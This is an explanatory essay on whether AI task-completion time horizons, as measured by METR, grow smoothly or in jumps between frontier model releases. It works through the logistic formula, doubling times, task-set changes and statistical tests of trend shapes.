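# Do AI Task Horizons Grow Smoothly or in Jumps Between Frontier Models?

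## What a time horizon is, and what counts as a jump

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled human an hour, on more of the shorter ones and on fewer of the longer ones. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. On its chart of horizons against release dates, the best models since 2019 lie near a straight line, but some releases stand well above it, and in some periods horizons seem to change little. These departures could be scatter around steady growth, or horizons could be growing in jumps.

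Forecasters can extend a steady trend to predict when horizons will reach a given length. If growth comes in bursts, the long-run average may still hold over several years, but it is a poor guide to the next model. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, describes facing this problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, a little above the long-run trend. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at around 12 hours. Measured in doublings, that was more than half the growth her median allowed for the whole year. She did not take the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she judged her forecast much too conservative. If the step was a burst, slow months should follow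 and the forecast might still prove right, but it had little chance if the pace itself had risen.

Several influential forecasts of fast AI progress, including the *AI 2027* scenario, build on the time horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to using it this way at all, because data from inside OpenAI and Google point to much shorter horizons on real work, and the OpenAI data also point to much slower growth. His objection concerns how well success on test tasks carries over to real work. Whether horizons on the test tasks grow smoothly or in jumps is a separate question, which can be studied without resolving his objection.

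### How METR measures a horizon

Ordinary benchmarks can't track AI progress for long. Once models reach the top score, researchers write a harder test, and the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains this problem in plain language. METR avoids it by putting easy and hard tasks on the same scale, the time each takes a person.

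In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. The tasks include identifying which of four files is a shell script (three seconds), fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes), and writing custom graphics-processor code that makes a trading program up to thirty times faster (eight hours). A program scores the result of each task. When a task allows partial scores, the researchers set a threshold at roughly human performance, so that every attempt counts as a success or a failure.

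The researchers then timed professionals, who had about five years of experience on average and made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. The professionals had no prior knowledge of the code or the project, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. On a handful of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

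METR then runs each model on the same tasks inside a scaffold, software that gives the model tools such as a command line and returns the result of each action. Each model attempted each task about eight times in the 2025 study. The current procedure uses six attempts, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR keeps its estimates. For each model, the researchers fit an S-shaped logistic curve relating the chance of success to the time a task takes humans. The curve falls as tasks get longer, and the model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Each task in a family of n similar tasks has weight 1/√n, so that variants of one puzzle do not dominate the fit.

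A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model has an even chance on each two-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them.

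METR has changed the task set twice since the original, TH1, of March 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced TH1.1, which has 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, compared with 14 in TH1. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that the best models already solved almost all of the tasks in TH1.1. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced TH2 on 20 November 2026. TH2 adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Changing the task set can change the horizon measured for the same model. The move from TH1 to TH1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 by 57%. A difference between two models' horizons therefore means little unless both were measured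 on the same tasks.

### The formula, with an example

The success curve has two parameters:

logit p = a − b · log₂(t)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human task length in minutes, and logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The parameter a rises with the general ability of the model. The parameter b is the price of length: each time the task length doubles, the log-odds of success fall by b. At an even chance the odds are 1 and the logit is 0, so log₂(t) = a/b, and the 50% horizon is

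h = 2^(a/b).

Kwa and colleagues write the same curve with h as an explicit parameter, which is equivalent to setting a = b · log₂(h). Their method resembles item response theory, a statistical approach used in many school and university exams, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates together. METR instead fixes each task's difficulty in advance, using the human times. It therefore estimates each model's horizon separately, and a new release cannot change the estimates for older models, as it could if difficulty depended on which models had taken the test.

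METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about b = 0.6 on the original tasks. With that slope, a model with a 60-minute horizon has a = 0.6 × log₂(60) ≈ 3.54, and each doubling of task length divides its odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. Its predicted success rate is 77% on 15-minute tasks, 65% on half-hour tasks, 50% at one hour, 35% at two hours and 14% at eight.

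The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same model succeeds four times out of five. At p = 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1 and the logit is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so log₂(t) = (3.54 − 1.39) / 0.6 ≈ 3.6 and t ≈ 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon across the models they tested.

The ratio between the two horizons is 2^(1.39/b), which depends only on b. If b is the same from model to model, the 50% and 80% horizons grow by the same factor, and any jump appears in both. If b changes, they grow by different factors. Suppose the next model also has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes but a slope of 0.8. Its 80% horizon is then 18 minutes, 1.5 times the previous model's, so a chart of 80% horizons shows a jump that is absent from the chart of 50% horizons.

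With b = 0.6 in the formula, a must rise by 0.6 to double a model's horizon. If the horizon starts at one hour, this raises the chance of success from 50% to 65% on a one-hour task and from 14% to 23% on an eight-hour task. It makes little difference on a one-minute task, where the old model already succeeded 97% of the time. A gain of about 15 percentage points on tasks near the model's limit is useful, but smaller than "twice the horizon" suggests, and a modest error in success rates on the longest tasks is enough to make the horizon appear to double.

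### Why the chart has a logarithmic axis

In the 2025 study, horizons ranged from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300. On an ordinary axis tall enough to show o3, the early models all lie flat along the bottom. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals therefore follows a straight line, and a point above the line suggests faster growth, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for AI systems than the step from 30 minutes to five hours, although both cover the same distance on a logarithmic axis.

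To get a doubling time, one fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log₂(h) = c + x/D

where x is the release date in months. The slope of the line, 1/D, is the number of doublings per month, and D is the doubling time. A line that climbs 1.7 doublings a year has a doubling time of 12/1.7, or about seven months. It is often easier to think in factors per year. Seven months corresponds to a factor of 3.3 a year and four months to a factor of 8. In METR's comparison of domains, only record releases count towards the trend line, that is, models whose horizon exceeds that of every earlier model. A weak release therefore cannot pull the line down. It simply does not appear, and a plateau looks like a gap between points or a run of very small steps.

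With a constant doubling time of six months, a one-hour horizon becomes four hours after one year, 64 hours after three and 1,024 hours after five. Each doubling adds as many hours as the entire previous horizon, so new records look like leaps when measured in hours, even if the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. In this debate, "smooth" means that the horizon grows by the same multiple each month, even if that growth is fast and hard to prepare for. A jump is a departure from that multiple, however many hours the release adds.

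The waiting time between releases belongs in the calculation too. The excess of a new record over the trend, in doublings, is

log₂(h_new / h_old) − (months between them) / D.

Lee points out that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the estimated horizon of the previous leader, released only two months earlier. Two months of ordinary progress would multiply the horizon by 1.2 if the doubling time is seven months, or by 1.4 if it is four. That leaves a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 unexplained. Because the interval around the estimate was so wide, Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

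### Four shapes of growth

A steady exponential has a constant doubling time. Individual releases scatter above and below the trend line, but the scatter has no pattern over time, so one model landing above the line doesn't make the next more likely to land above it.

A level jump is a one-off rise in the time horizon, after which growth continues at the old pace from the higher level. In the equation for the line, c increases once by some amount J and D stays the same, so every later horizon is 2^J times what it would have been. On the logarithmic chart, the trends before and after the jump are parallel lines with a step between them.

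In a slope change, D moves to a new value and stays there. If the old and new lines meet at the date of the change, the trend bends without a step, and no single model has to stand out.

In a pattern of bursts and plateaus, several doublings come close together, then new releases add much less than the trend predicts for a while, and the cycle repeats. The chart looks like a staircase. A line fitted through it can still have a stable slope over many years, so a good long-run fit does not rule out this pattern.

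The following invented series illustrate the differences. In each, a record release comes every six months, the first has a horizon of one hour, and the horizon initially doubles every six months. The series are identical through month 12 and differ after that. All horizons are in hours.

| Month | Steady exponential | Level jump | Slope change | Bursts and plateaus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
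| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 18 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 24 | 16 | 32 | 32 × 2 = 64 | 17 |
| 30 | 32 | 64 | 256 | 18 |
| 36 | 64 | 128 | 1,024 | 64 |

In the level-jump column, the horizon doubles one extra time at month 18 and then goes back to doubling every six months. In the slope-change column, it doubles every three months from month 12 on. In the last column, it grows in a burst at month 18, stays almost flat for a year, and then grows in a second burst to exactly the level it would have reached with steady growth.

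At month 18 these three columns are identical. A forecaster at that date knows that a model has twice the expected horizon, but she cannot tell from the data which column is right. Six months later the columns show 17, 32 and 64 hours, and perfect measurements would distinguish them. Real horizons have wide error bars, however, and the level jump and the slope change separate only gradually, by 1/D₂ − 1/D₁ doublings per month, where D₁ is the old doubling time and D₂ the new one. In the table, the gap between them grows by one doubling every six months. For a change from seven months to four, figures close to those in METR's early work, it grows by one doubling about every nine months. If the measurements could not resolve differences smaller than a factor of four, both explanations would then fit the data for more than a year and a half.

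A single jump in the middle of the data can make the fitted trend faster even if the underlying pace does not change. A least-squares line through all seven points of the level-jump column has a doubling time of 4.9 months, although the doubling time was six months both before and after the jump.

Long-range forecasts are more sensitive to the doubling time than to the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues started from the model o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, and a doubling time of 218 days, and asked when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They calculated that this would take eight doublings, or 4.8 years from o1's release. The date would be 0.6 years later if all horizons were really half as long, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long. Similarly, a level jump of one doubling brings every later milestone forward by only one doubling time,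 while the effect of a slope change grows the further ahead the milestone is. Mistaking a jump for a lasting change of pace can therefore make a long-range forecast wrong by years.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had measured a fairly regular trend in time horizons on cybersecurity tasks until two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, far exceeded it. In the spring of 2026, the institute could not yet say whether this was "an isolated break" or the beginning of a faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

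By November the argument had shifted to which models to include. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors), the blogger thezvi discusses a METR study of progress at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. He grants that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks adding the company's internal models rules that reading out. The evidence is a general capability score, not a time horizon, but the choice between a level jump and a slope change is the same.

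What counts as a jump also depends on the period a chart covers. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written after the release of TH1.1, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable fraction of computing budgets. If that prediction is right, the recent speedup will look like a change in slope on a chart that ends in 2026 but like one long burst on a chart that runs to 2030.

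## The record from GPT-4 to late 2026, release by release

Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the longest measured horizon grew from under four minutes to at least 16 hours. That is about eight doublings in 37 months, or one every four and a half months. The growth was uneven, with some records barely beating the previous one after half a year and others doubling it within two months.

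The table below lists the releases that set a record on TH1.1, the task set METR introduced in January 2026. Most values come from the post that introduced it. An asterisk marks a value that METR published before 3 March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in its calculations. Lee gave the round numbers for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 in April, after the correction. The figure for GPT-5.2 is half that for Opus 4.6, based on his remark that Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon. The last column shows the doubling time that would have produced each step if growth since the previous record had been steady. It is the number of days between the two releases divided by the number of doublings gained.

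| Record release | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Days since last record | Multiple gained | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4* | 14 Mar 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | – | – | – |
| GPT-4, November version* | 6 Nov 2023 | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 min | 237 | 1.03 | over 8 years |
| GPT-4o* | 13 May 2024 | 5 min | 3–10 min | 189 | 1.4 | about 400 days |
| o1 | 5 Dec 2024 | 40 min | – | 206 | 8 | about 70 days |
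| Claude 3.7 Sonnet* | 24 Feb 2025 | 60 min | 32–106 min | 81 | 1.5 | 138 days |
| o3* | 16 Apr 2025 | 121 min | 74–201 min | 51 | 2.0 | 50 days |
| GPT-5* | 7 Aug 2025 | 214 min | 117–480 min | 113 | 1.8 | 137 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5* | 24 Nov 2025 | 320 min | 170–729 min | 109 | 1.5 | 188 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | about 6 h | – | 17 | 1.1 | about 100 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 12 h | 5.3–66 h | 56 | 2 | 56 days |
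| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | at least 16 h | – | about 60 | at least 1.3 | at most about 150 days |

The table omits a few intermediate releases. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out in the week before Claude Opus 4.5, and METR added TH1.1 estimates for both in February 2026. If any of these models held the record, one of the table's steps would split into smaller ones, but the total gain would be the same.

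### The slow year and the climb to o1

The record time horizon hardly rose in the 14 months after GPT-4. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 gained a few seconds, Claude 3 Opus reached about four minutes in March 2024, and GPT-4o reached five. METR measured six minutes for GPT-4o when it ran the same tasks on its older software. The horizon therefore grew by between half and three quarters of a doubling in 426 days. At the average pace from GPT-4 to late 2026, it would have doubled three times.

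The time horizon then grew eightfold in less than seven months. The increase came from o1-preview and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which the company trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before answering. People understandably describe this as a burst, in which growth under the old training method had stalled and a new method restarted it.

The climb to o1 looks less dramatic in terms of task difficulty. When Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task equally harder, he found almost no rise in difficulty between about 2 and 30 minutes. Most of the climb from 5 minutes to 40 falls in that range, where a modest gain in ability raises the horizon a lot. The slow year before the climb looks even slower by this measure. It falls in the same range, yet the horizon rose only from 3.5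 minutes to 5, so ability on these tasks must have improved very little.

The timing of the stall depends partly on the task set. On TH1, the original set, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, its November version 8.5 and GPT-4o 9.2. Most of the gain on TH1 came in the first eight months, whereas most of the gain on TH1.1 came in the next six. Over the full 14 months, growth on both sets was slower than in any later stretch of the record, with a doubling time of about 18 months on TH1 and between 18 and 27 months on TH1.1.

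### Uneven steps in 2025

Growth since o1 has been faster and more regular. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, 14 months later, the record rose 18-fold, or one doubling every 102 days. o3 stands out for doubling the record only 51 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each came after a gap about twice as long and raised the record by less, so the implied doubling time rose from 50 days for o3 to 137 and then 188. Someone reading this column in late 2025 could reasonably have concluded that progress was slowing.

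Some prominent releases set no record. Claude Opus 4 came out five weeks after o3 with a horizon of 101 minutes, 20 minutes short of o3's. Anthropic's models on their own, however, improved at a nearly constant rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 had horizons of 60, 101 and 320 minutes, and the two steps between them imply doubling times of 116 and 112 days, though with only three models this regularity could be luck. Still, the uneven steps of 2025 come partly from the record passing back and forth between companies whose release dates are largely unrelated.

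A more serious problem for anyone reading meaning into single steps is that the pattern changes with the task set. METR measured four of the table's five record models of 2025 on both TH1 and TH1.1:

| Step | Days | On TH1 | On TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 51 | ×1.7, doubling in 68 days | ×2.0, doubling in 50 days |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | ×1.5, doubling in 204 days | ×1.8, doubling in 137 days |
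| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | ×2.1, doubling in 102 days | ×1.5, doubling in 188 days |
| Whole period | 273 | ×5.2, doubling in 115 days | ×5.3, doubling in 113 days |

On TH1, GPT-5 was a disappointment and Opus 4.5 was a large jump. On TH1.1, which covered the same models and kept most of the tasks, GPT-5 did better and the step to Opus 4.5 was the slowest. Changing the tasks altered which steps looked fast or slow, but the average pace over the full nine months stayed almost exactly the same.

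The choice of models can have a similar effect. Commenting on that day's GPT-5 results in *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) listed the current TH1 horizons as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, 1 hour 50 for Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 for GPT-5. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out 84 days after o3 and 29 days before GPT-5. Including it splits the summer of 2025 from one slowish step, with a doubling time of 197 days, into a near standstill (326 days) followed by a quick step (92 days). METR did not include Grok 4 in the TH1.1 estimates it published in January, so the standstill does not appear in the first table.

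Opus 4.5 produced a jump in 50% horizons on TH1 in November 2025, but 80% horizons plateaued. Its 50% horizon was a record 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. GPT-5 had already reached 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was thus more than double GPT-5's, while its 80% horizon was only 8% longer. In the logistic curve, b fell from about 0.57 for GPT-5 to about 0.4 for Opus 4.5.

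### Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and the end of the scale

Claude Opus 4.6 doubled the record 56 days after GPT-5.2. The pace was similar measured from Opus 4.5, with the horizon rising from 320 minutes to 12 hours in 73 days, or doubling every 62 days. However, this comparison uses an estimate for Opus 4.5 from before the March 2026 correction and one for Opus 4.6 from after it. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, and using uncorrected values for both models gives a doubling time of 51 days.

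The correction matters much more for GPT-5.2, which arrived only 17 days after Opus 4.5. The table's 100-day doubling time compares a corrected horizon for GPT-5.2 with an uncorrected one for Opus 4.5. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5 in the same proportion as Opus 4.6, the doubling time would fall below 40 days. The implied doubling time is close to meaningless over so short a gap, because a small error in either horizon is as large as the gain.

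On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and posted a notice that TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, describes the excitement on Twitter, where some users took the result as a sign that AI was "taking off".

Mythos Preview's 16-hour value is weak evidence about jumps because it is a lower bound. If the true horizon was 16 hours, it was a third longer than Opus 4.6's 12 hours two months earlier, and growth had slowed slightly. If it was 24 hours, the record had doubled in two months for the second time in a row. If it was 48 hours, Mythos Preview was the largest jump since o1. TH1.1 has too few long tasks to distinguish these cases.

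The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks much of the reaction was a mistake. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that the chart covers only software tasks, that 50% is a low bar, and that Mythos Preview may not be far off trend on other measures. He also rejects the claim that the model "broke" the chart, since METR's tasks leave plenty of headroom at a required success rate of 80% or 95%. This is a fair point about measurement, because an 80% horizon is short enough to fall within the range where METR has many tasks even when the 50% horizon does not. But the 80% horizon can't replace the missing 50% figure, since Opus 4.5's 50% horizon had just jumped while its 80% horizon stayed about the same.

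The record may also have gaps after February. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models it had not measured, and asks readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

### METR's update of 20 November 2026

METR built TH2 to supply the missing long tasks. Across TH1.1 and TH2, Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is close to the 102-day doubling time from o1 to Opus 4.6 and somewhat longer than the 89 days METR had calculated in January for models released since 2024. With the longer tasks included, the average pace of 2026 looks much like that of 2025. In May it was still possible that Mythos Preview marked the start of much faster growth, or that growth was about to stall after a burst. The new estimate counts against both. It is weaker evidence about single releases, because an average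 over many months can hide steps in either direction.

The new horizons depend on human times that are harder to establish, because timing professionals on tasks as long as those in TH2 is slow and expensive. Even in TH1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If estimates for the longest tasks are all 50% too high, every horizon that depends on them is 50% too long. That error equals 0.6 doublings, or two months of growth at the reported pace.

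An independent reanalysis supports METR's doubling time more than the horizons behind it. METR treats the human task times as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) instead carries the uncertainty from small numbers of attempts, failed attempts and estimated times through to the horizons. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

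An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the whole chart up or down without changing the steps between models. Only errors that differ between models can distort those steps. The range from 28% to 47% is such a difference, but it is small and could add or remove at most 0.2 doublings between two releases. For the step from o3 to GPT-5, that would put the implied doubling time between 110 and 180 days.

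ErnestScribbler has not tested one possible bias, because doing so requires more data from METR. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than a typical expert would need. The measured horizons of recent models would then be too low compared with those of early models, and true growth would be faster than the chart suggests.

Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on work that calls for judgment, and the results were weaker. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by *MIT Technology Review*. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used similar material to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release. The five tasks in that evaluation included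 a dataset of rated conceptual arguments and a contest to speed up the training of a small language model.

Models improved somewhat at evaluation design. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". That is hard to reconcile with the lack of even one useful design, unless the bar is well below usefulness. The ratings also can't show whether the improvement was gradual or sudden, because on a scale with so few grades, even steady monthly progress looks like a jump when a model crosses from one grade to the next. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on tasks without an automatic check will remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long argued for more realistic tests, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

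OpenAI's internal figures suggest a similar gap. *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on real research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. On METR's tasks, a six-hour horizon like GPT-5.2's corresponds to a success rate of about 65% at three hours, if b is 0.6. The steps in the first table are therefore steps on self-contained tasks that a program can score, and other kinds of work need not show the same jumps.

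### Can joining two task sets create or hide a step?

The 3.6-month figure depends on treating horizons from TH1.1 and TH2 as one series. Suppose a model's horizon on TH2 is k times its horizon on TH1.1. A chart that uses TH1.1 for older models and TH2 for newer ones will then have a step of log₂(k) doublings at the switch, even if no model improved. If k is below 1, the step is downward and can cancel a real gain.

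METR's previous change of tasks gives an idea of how much a switch can affect the record. Moving from TH1 to TH1.1 multiplied the horizon of GPT-4's November version by 0.43, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 1.07, o3's by 1.29, GPT-5's by 1.55 and Opus 4.5's by 1.11. If METR had kept its TH1 values for models up to o3 and used TH1.1 from GPT-5 on, the record would have gone from 94 minutes for o3 to 214 for GPT-5, a doubling every 95 days. With both models measured on the same set, the doubling time is 204 days on TH1 and 137 on TH1.1. If the switch had come just before GPT-4o, that model's horizon would have been 5 minutes, below the 8.5 already recorded for GPT-4's November version, and it would not have set a record.

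METR did combine the two sets, because it had not rerun any model from before 2023 on TH1.1. It used TH1 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and TH1.1 values for all later models. GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% while GPT-3.5's stayed the same, so the step between them shrank by 35%. The points fitted a straight line slightly less well, but the doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, because a step of that size makes little difference to an average over six years.

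An artificial step in measured horizons makes more difference over two years. For evenly spaced releases, a step of J doublings halfway through a period of T months adds about 1.5 × J/T doublings a month to the slope of a fitted line. If TH2 raised horizons by a factor of 1.55, as TH1.1 did for GPT-5, J would be 0.63. Over 24 months, a true doubling time of 4.2 months would then appear as 3.6 months. An error of that size could be mistaken for a modest acceleration, though it is too small to explain the whole trend.

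The remedy is to run some of the same models on both sets and compare the results. One or two shared models are not enough, since the factors above range from 0.43 to 1.55 and depend on where a model's horizon lies. Shared models near the top of the old scale matter most for joining the two sets, but their horizons are also the worst measured. Mythos Preview has only a lower bound on TH1.1, so a chart that uses it to align the sets could hide a real jump or show one that is only a conversion error. Steps measured entirely within TH1.1 or entirely within TH2 avoid this problem. A step from a model measured only on TH1.1 to one measured only on TH2 deserves little weight until another measure confirms it.

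### Reading the uneven steps

At face value, the record looks like a staircase. It is flat from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and climbs steeply to o1, followed by a quick step to o3, two slower steps and another quick one to Opus 4.6. The same points can also look like a straight line. *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, an autumn 2026 post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes the gains since GPT-4 as "startlingly regular", with eight doublings by April 2026. The count is right, but it depends only on the two end points, so it doesn't show how evenly the doublings were spread between them.

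Since o1, the record fits smooth growth better than jumps. A trend line from o1 to Opus 4.6, doubling every 102 days, predicts each step between records to within about half a doubling. The step to o3 was larger than predicted by a factor of 1.4, and the step to Opus 4.5 was smaller by the same factor. Both differences are smaller than the uncertainty intervals around individual horizon estimates, and smaller than the change in GPT-5's estimate between TH1 and TH1.1.

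Measurement error also produces alternating fast and slow steps. Each horizon is the end of one step and the start of the next, so an estimate that is too high makes the first step look too fast and the second too slow. If o3's true horizon was 100 minutes, which is well inside its interval, instead of the estimated 121, the implied doubling times before and after it change from 50 and 137 days to 69 and 103. Error in the o3 estimate may therefore account for much of the apparent burst in the spring of 2025 and of the slowdown after it.

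This explanation does not work for 2023 and 2024. From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the horizon grew by two and a half fewer doublings than it would have at the average pace, a shortfall of nearly a factor of six, and growth was slow on both task sets. The slowdown was probably real, but it happened only once. A single stall followed by faster growth fits a lasting change of pace about as well as it fits the first cycle of a repeating pattern, and the arrival of reasoning models would explain either. Evidence for a pattern of bursts and plateaus would have to include a second stall, with many months in which several developers release strong models and the horizon barely moves. METR's measurements show no such period in the two years after o1-preview.

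## Testing whether the trend is one line, two lines or a curve

A straight line on the logarithmic chart, a line that bends once and a curve that keeps getting steeper all pass fairly close to the measured horizons. Researchers choose between them by fitting each to the same data and comparing the errors, but they have to allow for the number of parameters in each shape. A straight line has two parameters, a starting level and a slope, and a line with one bend adds two more, a second slope and the date of the bend. Extra parameters can reduce the error just by fitting noise, so a closer fit is weak evidence by itself.

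One remedy is to charge a price for every parameter. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, does so with the formula

BIC = n · ln(RSS / n) + k · ln(n)

where n is the number of AI models on the chart, k is the number of parameters, and RSS is the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the fitted shape. Lower values are better. With ten models, two extra parameters add 2 × ln 10, or 4.6, so the more flexible shape wins only if it cuts the RSS by at least 37%.

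As a small worked example, the fits below use the ten record-setting releases from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. Errors are in doublings, and the fit with two separate lines splits the releases between GPT-4o and o1.

| Shape | Parameters | RSS | BIC compared with one line | Doubling time at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 5.1 | 0 | 125 days |
| Line with one bend | 4 | 1.0 | −12 | 96 days |
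| Two separate lines | 4 | 0.4 | −20 | 111 days |

A single line fits poorly here, even after the BIC penalty for the separate lines' extra parameters. It misses GPT-4o by one and a half doublings, while the separate lines miss no release by more than about a third of a doubling. Counting the split date as a fifth parameter would raise the last BIC by only 2.3.

Researchers can also use cross-validation, which fits each shape to some of the AI models and scores its predictions for the rest. Holding back the latest releases imitates forecasting. A curve that has fit noise usually predicts the held-back models badly, so this method penalizes excess flexibility without needing a formula for the penalty.

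Researchers can also remove one model at a time to see whether the best fit depends on a single release. In the worked example, the single line still fits clearly worse than the alternatives without GPT-4o, but the bent line and the two separate lines fit equally well. The evidence that the horizon jumped therefore depends on one estimate, GPT-4o's five minutes, while the evidence for a change of pace remains without it.

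### Later windows give faster growth

METR's published doubling times differ mainly in how far back the data go.

| Task set | Releases since | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, 2025 paper | 2019 | 207 days | 166–240 |
| TH1, January 2026 | 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 |
| TH1.1, with TH1 values before 2023 | 2019 | 196 days | – |
| TH1, January 2026 | 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 |
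| TH1.1 | 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 |
| TH1, January 2026 | 2024 | 109 days | – |
| TH1.1 | 2024 | 89 days | – |

A horizon that doubles every 207 days grows 3.4-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. Kwa and colleagues had already suggested in their 2025 paper that growth might have been faster in 2024 and early 2025. They calculated a doubling time of 143 days from the 2024 models alone. They also found that o3 lay above the long-run line, with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that scatter alone would rarely put a model so far from it.

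The estimated doubling time since 2023 also depends on the task set. It fell from 165 to 131 days when METR switched from TH1 to TH1.1. The new estimate lies inside the old interval, but METR warns that this is little reassurance because the interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and TH1 and TH1.1 share many tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so show a slightly different trend.

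A shorter, later window gives a faster pace if growth really sped up, since the window contains less of the slow period. It can also do so if the pace never changed and one jump fell inside the window. For evenly spaced releases, a jump of J doublings adds

6 · f · (1 − f) · J / T

doublings per day to the slope of the fitted line, where T is the length of the window in days and f is the fraction of the window that had passed when the jump came. The same jump counts for more in a short window, as long as it doesn't sit close to either end.

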